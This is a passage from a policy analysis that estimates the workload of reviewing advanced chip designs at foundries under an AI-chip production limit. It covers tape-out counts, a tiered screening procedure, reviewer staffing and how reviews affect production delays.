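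The most demanding assumption is that inspectors can choose from all the lots. If 59 lots from the foundry's list all pass inspection, that is no evidence about a lot missing from the list. Inspectors therefore have to check the list against other records, such as deliveries of blank wafers and the exposures counted by the lithography machines. If a chip has 25 EUV layers, 1,000 lots of 25 wafers require 625,000 wafer exposures on EUV machines. A count of 700,000 would leave 75,000 unexplained, enough for 120 more lots. Test wafers and repeated exposures would account for some of the difference, and the foundry would have to document them.

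An undeclared factory would not appear in these records. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for such violations and report what they find to the international body.

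## How many designs would need review, and how long would it take?

TSMC manufactured 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, up from 11,878 for 522 customers in 2024. These totals include chips that customers taped out years ago, and most of them seem to use older processes. No inspection body could study that many layouts closely, but reviewers would mainly need to look at new designs at 7 nanometres and below, and foundries probably receive only a few hundred of those a year.

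### New designs at 7 nanometres and below

TSMC doesn't appear to publish an annual count of advanced tape-outs, but it has occasionally released running totals:

| Process family | Tape-outs so far | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 nm | more than 400 | End of 2022 |
| 5 and 4 nm | more than 150 | End of 2022 |
| 3 nm | more than 70 | April 2025 |
| 2 nm | about 25 | May 2026 |

The first two figures are forecasts from TSMC's 2022 technology symposium (TSMC, 2022). The 3-nanometre figure comes from Electronics Weekly's *TSMC dazzles in Amsterdam* (2025). *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports the 2-nanometre figure and more than 70 further customer projects in development.

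These counts total about 645 designs, or 5 percent of the number of products TSMC made in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the two largest counts are almost four years old. Though few, the designs made on these processes brought in 74 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue.

TSMC began volume production at 7 nanometres in 2018 and at 5 nanometres in 2020, so the totals to the end of 2022 work out to about 80 designs a year at 7 nanometres and 50 at 5 nanometres. The 3-nanometre family received about 28 a year. If customers still tape out designs at these rates, and 2 nanometres adds 25 a year, TSMC receives roughly 180 advanced designs a year.

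Interest in the newest process is growing quickly from a small base. TSMC's 2-nanometre process has had four times as many tape-outs as its 3-nanometre process had at the same stage (DIGITIMES, *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*). If that comparison is based on the 25 designs, the 3-nanometre process had only about six. Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC would add to the total, but there are no comparable counts for them. A round estimate of 300 new designs a year across all foundries seems reasonable.

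### How many could be AI chips?

High-performance computing brought in 58 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, but the company includes PCs, game consoles and base stations in that category. Smartphones brought in another 29 percent. TSMC expects both categories to drive new 2-nanometre designs, according to Counterpoint Research.

Estimating from revenue would also overstate the number of accelerator designs, because one successful design can fill many wafers. SemiWiki reports an expected elevenfold increase in wafers for AI accelerators between 2022 and 2026. Most of that increase would not add to the reviewers' work, because they check each design once, no matter how many chips the foundry makes from it.

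There is no published figure for how many new designs could reach an AI-chip threshold. If half of new designs are for high-performance computing and two in five of those are large enough to need a closer look, then 20 percent of new designs, or 60 a year, would need one. Anything from 10 to 30 percent seems plausible. Many of the designs examined would turn out to be server processors, network chips or gaming chips.

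The share would rise over time if the threshold stayed at 30 billion transistors, as in the US foundry rule. According to Electronics Weekly, TSMC's improved 2-nanometre process fits 1.2 times as much logic into the same area as its 3-nanometre predecessor, and the A14 process, due in 2028, should add more than 20 percent again. Together, these gains would let a die reach the threshold with about 30 percent less area. Phone processors could then cross it without becoming much more useful for training AI models. The planned increase in the threshold to 40 billion for products without HBM would roughly offset the gains in density.

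### Designs that come back

A design rarely goes to the foundry only once. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with the Wilson Research Group, found that only 5 percent of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. First-silicon success means the first version was good enough for production. Even if all the other projects needed just one more tape-out, the average would be 1.95 per design, and most respondents reported several.

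The survey is a rough guide. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 respondents working on such chips, so 5 percent is only about 16 people. Siemens also sells software for finding design errors before tape-out, so it has an interest in the result. Many respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are unusually complicated, but those are the chips a production limit would affect most. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says the decline up to 2024 was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud companies.

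TSMC's totals seem to count products, so these repeat tape-outs would be additional to them. If each design needed three tape-outs, 300 new designs a year would mean 900 submissions.

Most repeats should need little work. If a customer changes only the wiring, the geometric signature of the approved layout can confirm that nothing else changed. But new wiring can connect circuits that were idle before, so the original review has to count unconnected multipliers and treat any large field of spare gates as possible arithmetic circuitry. If the original review did this, a wiring revision might take a day.

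Moving a chip to a related process is another kind of repeat. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* describes two ways to move a 7-nanometre design to the 6-nanometre process. In a "re-tape-out", the die stays the same size and needs fewer masks. In a new tape-out, the designers use denser cells to make the die smaller. An automatic comparison might be enough for the re-tape-out, but the new tape-out changes the layout, so it would need a full review.

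### Shared test wafers

Customers who want only a few test chips can share a mask set, with each design taking up part of the exposure field. The industry calls this a shuttle. TSMC runs a shuttle for universities and says it extended the service to 7 nanometres in 2025.

A single mask set can therefore require 20 reviews instead of one. But if 20 designs share a field of 858 square millimetres, each gets about 43 square millimetres. At the H100's performance density, a die that size has a TPP of about 830, roughly half the lowest US threshold. A wafer with 60 exposure fields also yields only 60 copies of each design, so two wafers yield 120.

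An agreement could let such designs through after an automatic screen, provided the foundry prints no more than an agreed number of wafers. The customer would resubmit the design before ordering production masks. Inspectors would also have to examine shared masks one design at a time, because a picture of the whole mask would show the circuits of uninvolved customers.

### A tiered procedure

Closely reviewing all 900 submissions would be wasteful, since most come from designs that are plainly too small to matter. A procedure with three levels could look like this:

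| Level | Which designs | What happens | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic screen | All submissions | Software measures the die, estimates its transistor count and looks for HBM interfaces and links to other dies | Hours |
| Close review | Designs above the line, and a random sample of the rest | Reviewers check the floorplan, count the multipliers and extract the circuits of a few units | Two weeks |
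| Investigation | Designs that remain unclear | A larger team questions the designers and examines more of the layout | A month or more |

The search for links to other dies is meant to catch accelerators made of several small dies. The screen could run inside an information barrier.

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes similar levels of inspection for finding tampered hardware. Most devices would pass an automatic test of their power consumption, people would examine the few suspicious ones, and a laboratory would take apart even fewer. Basic electrical tests are cheap but miss sophisticated changes, while X-rays and dismantling are too slow to use on every device.

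The levels also fit the advice of Ilhan and colleagues to apply the strictest checks to the most critical chips. At tape-out, however, nobody can sort designs by importance, because the review has not yet determined what they are. The screen has to rely on clues that are easy to check, such as size and the number of wafers ordered. The wafer count is useful because a disguised accelerator matters much more if the customer wants 10,000 wafers than if it wants ten.

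A false alarm takes up two weeks of a team's time, whereas a missed accelerator could leave tens of thousands of chips uncounted. The accelerator most likely to be missed is a small, dense die without HBM. Lowering the area threshold to 82 square millimetres would catch dies as dense as the H100, but would also send many phone processors to close review. Having the software count multipliers on every die would be better, because it takes computing time instead of reviewers' time.

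Random checks are a weak safeguard against any single disguised design. If reviewers examine 5 percent of the designs that pass the screen, a disguised accelerator has a 95 percent chance of not being selected. The checks are more useful for finding out whether the screen regularly makes mistakes.

### An illustration of the staffing

This illustrative example assumes 300 new designs a year, three tape-outs for each, and a screen that sends 20 percent of new designs, or 60, to close review. Each first review takes a team of three people ten working days, or 30 person-days. The 60 designs also have 120 repeat tape-outs, three-quarters of which change only the wiring.

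| Task | Cases a year | Person-days per case | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First close review | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Investigation of unclear designs | 6 | 100 | 600 |
| Revision of the wiring only | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Revision with a full mask set | 30 | 15 | 450 |
| Random check of a design that passed | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| **Total** | | | **3,390** |

If each reviewer works 200 days a year, this takes 17 people. Sending 40 percent of new designs to close review would raise the number to 32. Without a screen, spending 30 person-days on each of the 900 submissions would take 135 people.

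Seventeen people are too few in practice, because designs don't arrive evenly. With 60 first reviews a year, an average of 2.4 are in progress on any working day. Three teams could cover that average, but if designs arrive at random, almost two-thirds would have to wait for a free team, according to a standard queueing formula. With five teams, only about one in nine would wait. Keeping five teams on duty all year takes about 19 people, and the other tasks need eight more, so 27 is a more realistic number. Even that may be low if several customers tape out just before the same product season.

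The weakest assumption is that a review takes ten days, since nobody has timed one on a real accelerator. If each took 30 days, the first reviews alone would need 27 people on the simple calculation. That would still be a small organisation next to TSMC, which employs more than 90,000 people, so the main reason for a screen is confidentiality rather than money. Without a screen, well over 100 outsiders would study the unreleased designs of nearly every major chip company. Even 27 reviewers could be hard to find, because they would need to understand advanced chip design and have no recent ties to the companies they review.

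### Does the review have to delay the chip?

If the foundry waited for a two-week review before making masks, the time from tape-out to the first wafers, usually two to four months, would increase by 12 to 23 percent. For an accelerator with sales of $10 billion a year, two weeks of sales are worth about $385 million, far more than the tens of millions that the masks cost. A chip with sales of $50 million a year would lose less than $2 million in sales, so its maker might prefer to wait for approval before paying for masks.

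The review could instead run while the foundry prepares the mask data, makes the masks and starts the first wafers. The foundry would hold the finished dies until the reviewers decided. A two-week review would then normally cause no delay, and even an investigation of a month or two could often finish in time. This would also suit customers whose foundry starts the lowest layers before the mask set is complete.

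The customer would bear the risk of an unfavourable decision, but because a production limit doesn't ban accelerators, it would lose money mainly if the allowance were already used up. The drawback for inspectors is that usable masks would exist before anyone had approved the design. Inspectors who don't trust the foundry might allow parallel work on ordinary designs but forbid making masks for unclear ones.

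Volume production starts later still. TSMC received the first customer design for a cheaper version of its 3-nanometre process in 2025 and expected volume production in 2026. It began receiving designs for its 5-nanometre automotive process in 2023, and some reached volume production in 2025. Part of that time was spent qualifying the chips for cars, so accelerators should reach volume production faster. But reviewers who needed more time could release a few hundred dies for testing and still decide before mass production.

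A delay would hurt most at the last revision, when the customer has fixed the remaining errors and wants to start selling. By then, reviewers should already know the design and only need to check what has changed. A customer could also request a provisional decision on the floorplan a few months before the first tape-out, when the large blocks are unlikely to change much. Reviewers would then only have to confirm that the final layout matched the floorplan, but the customer would have to reveal its plans even earlier.
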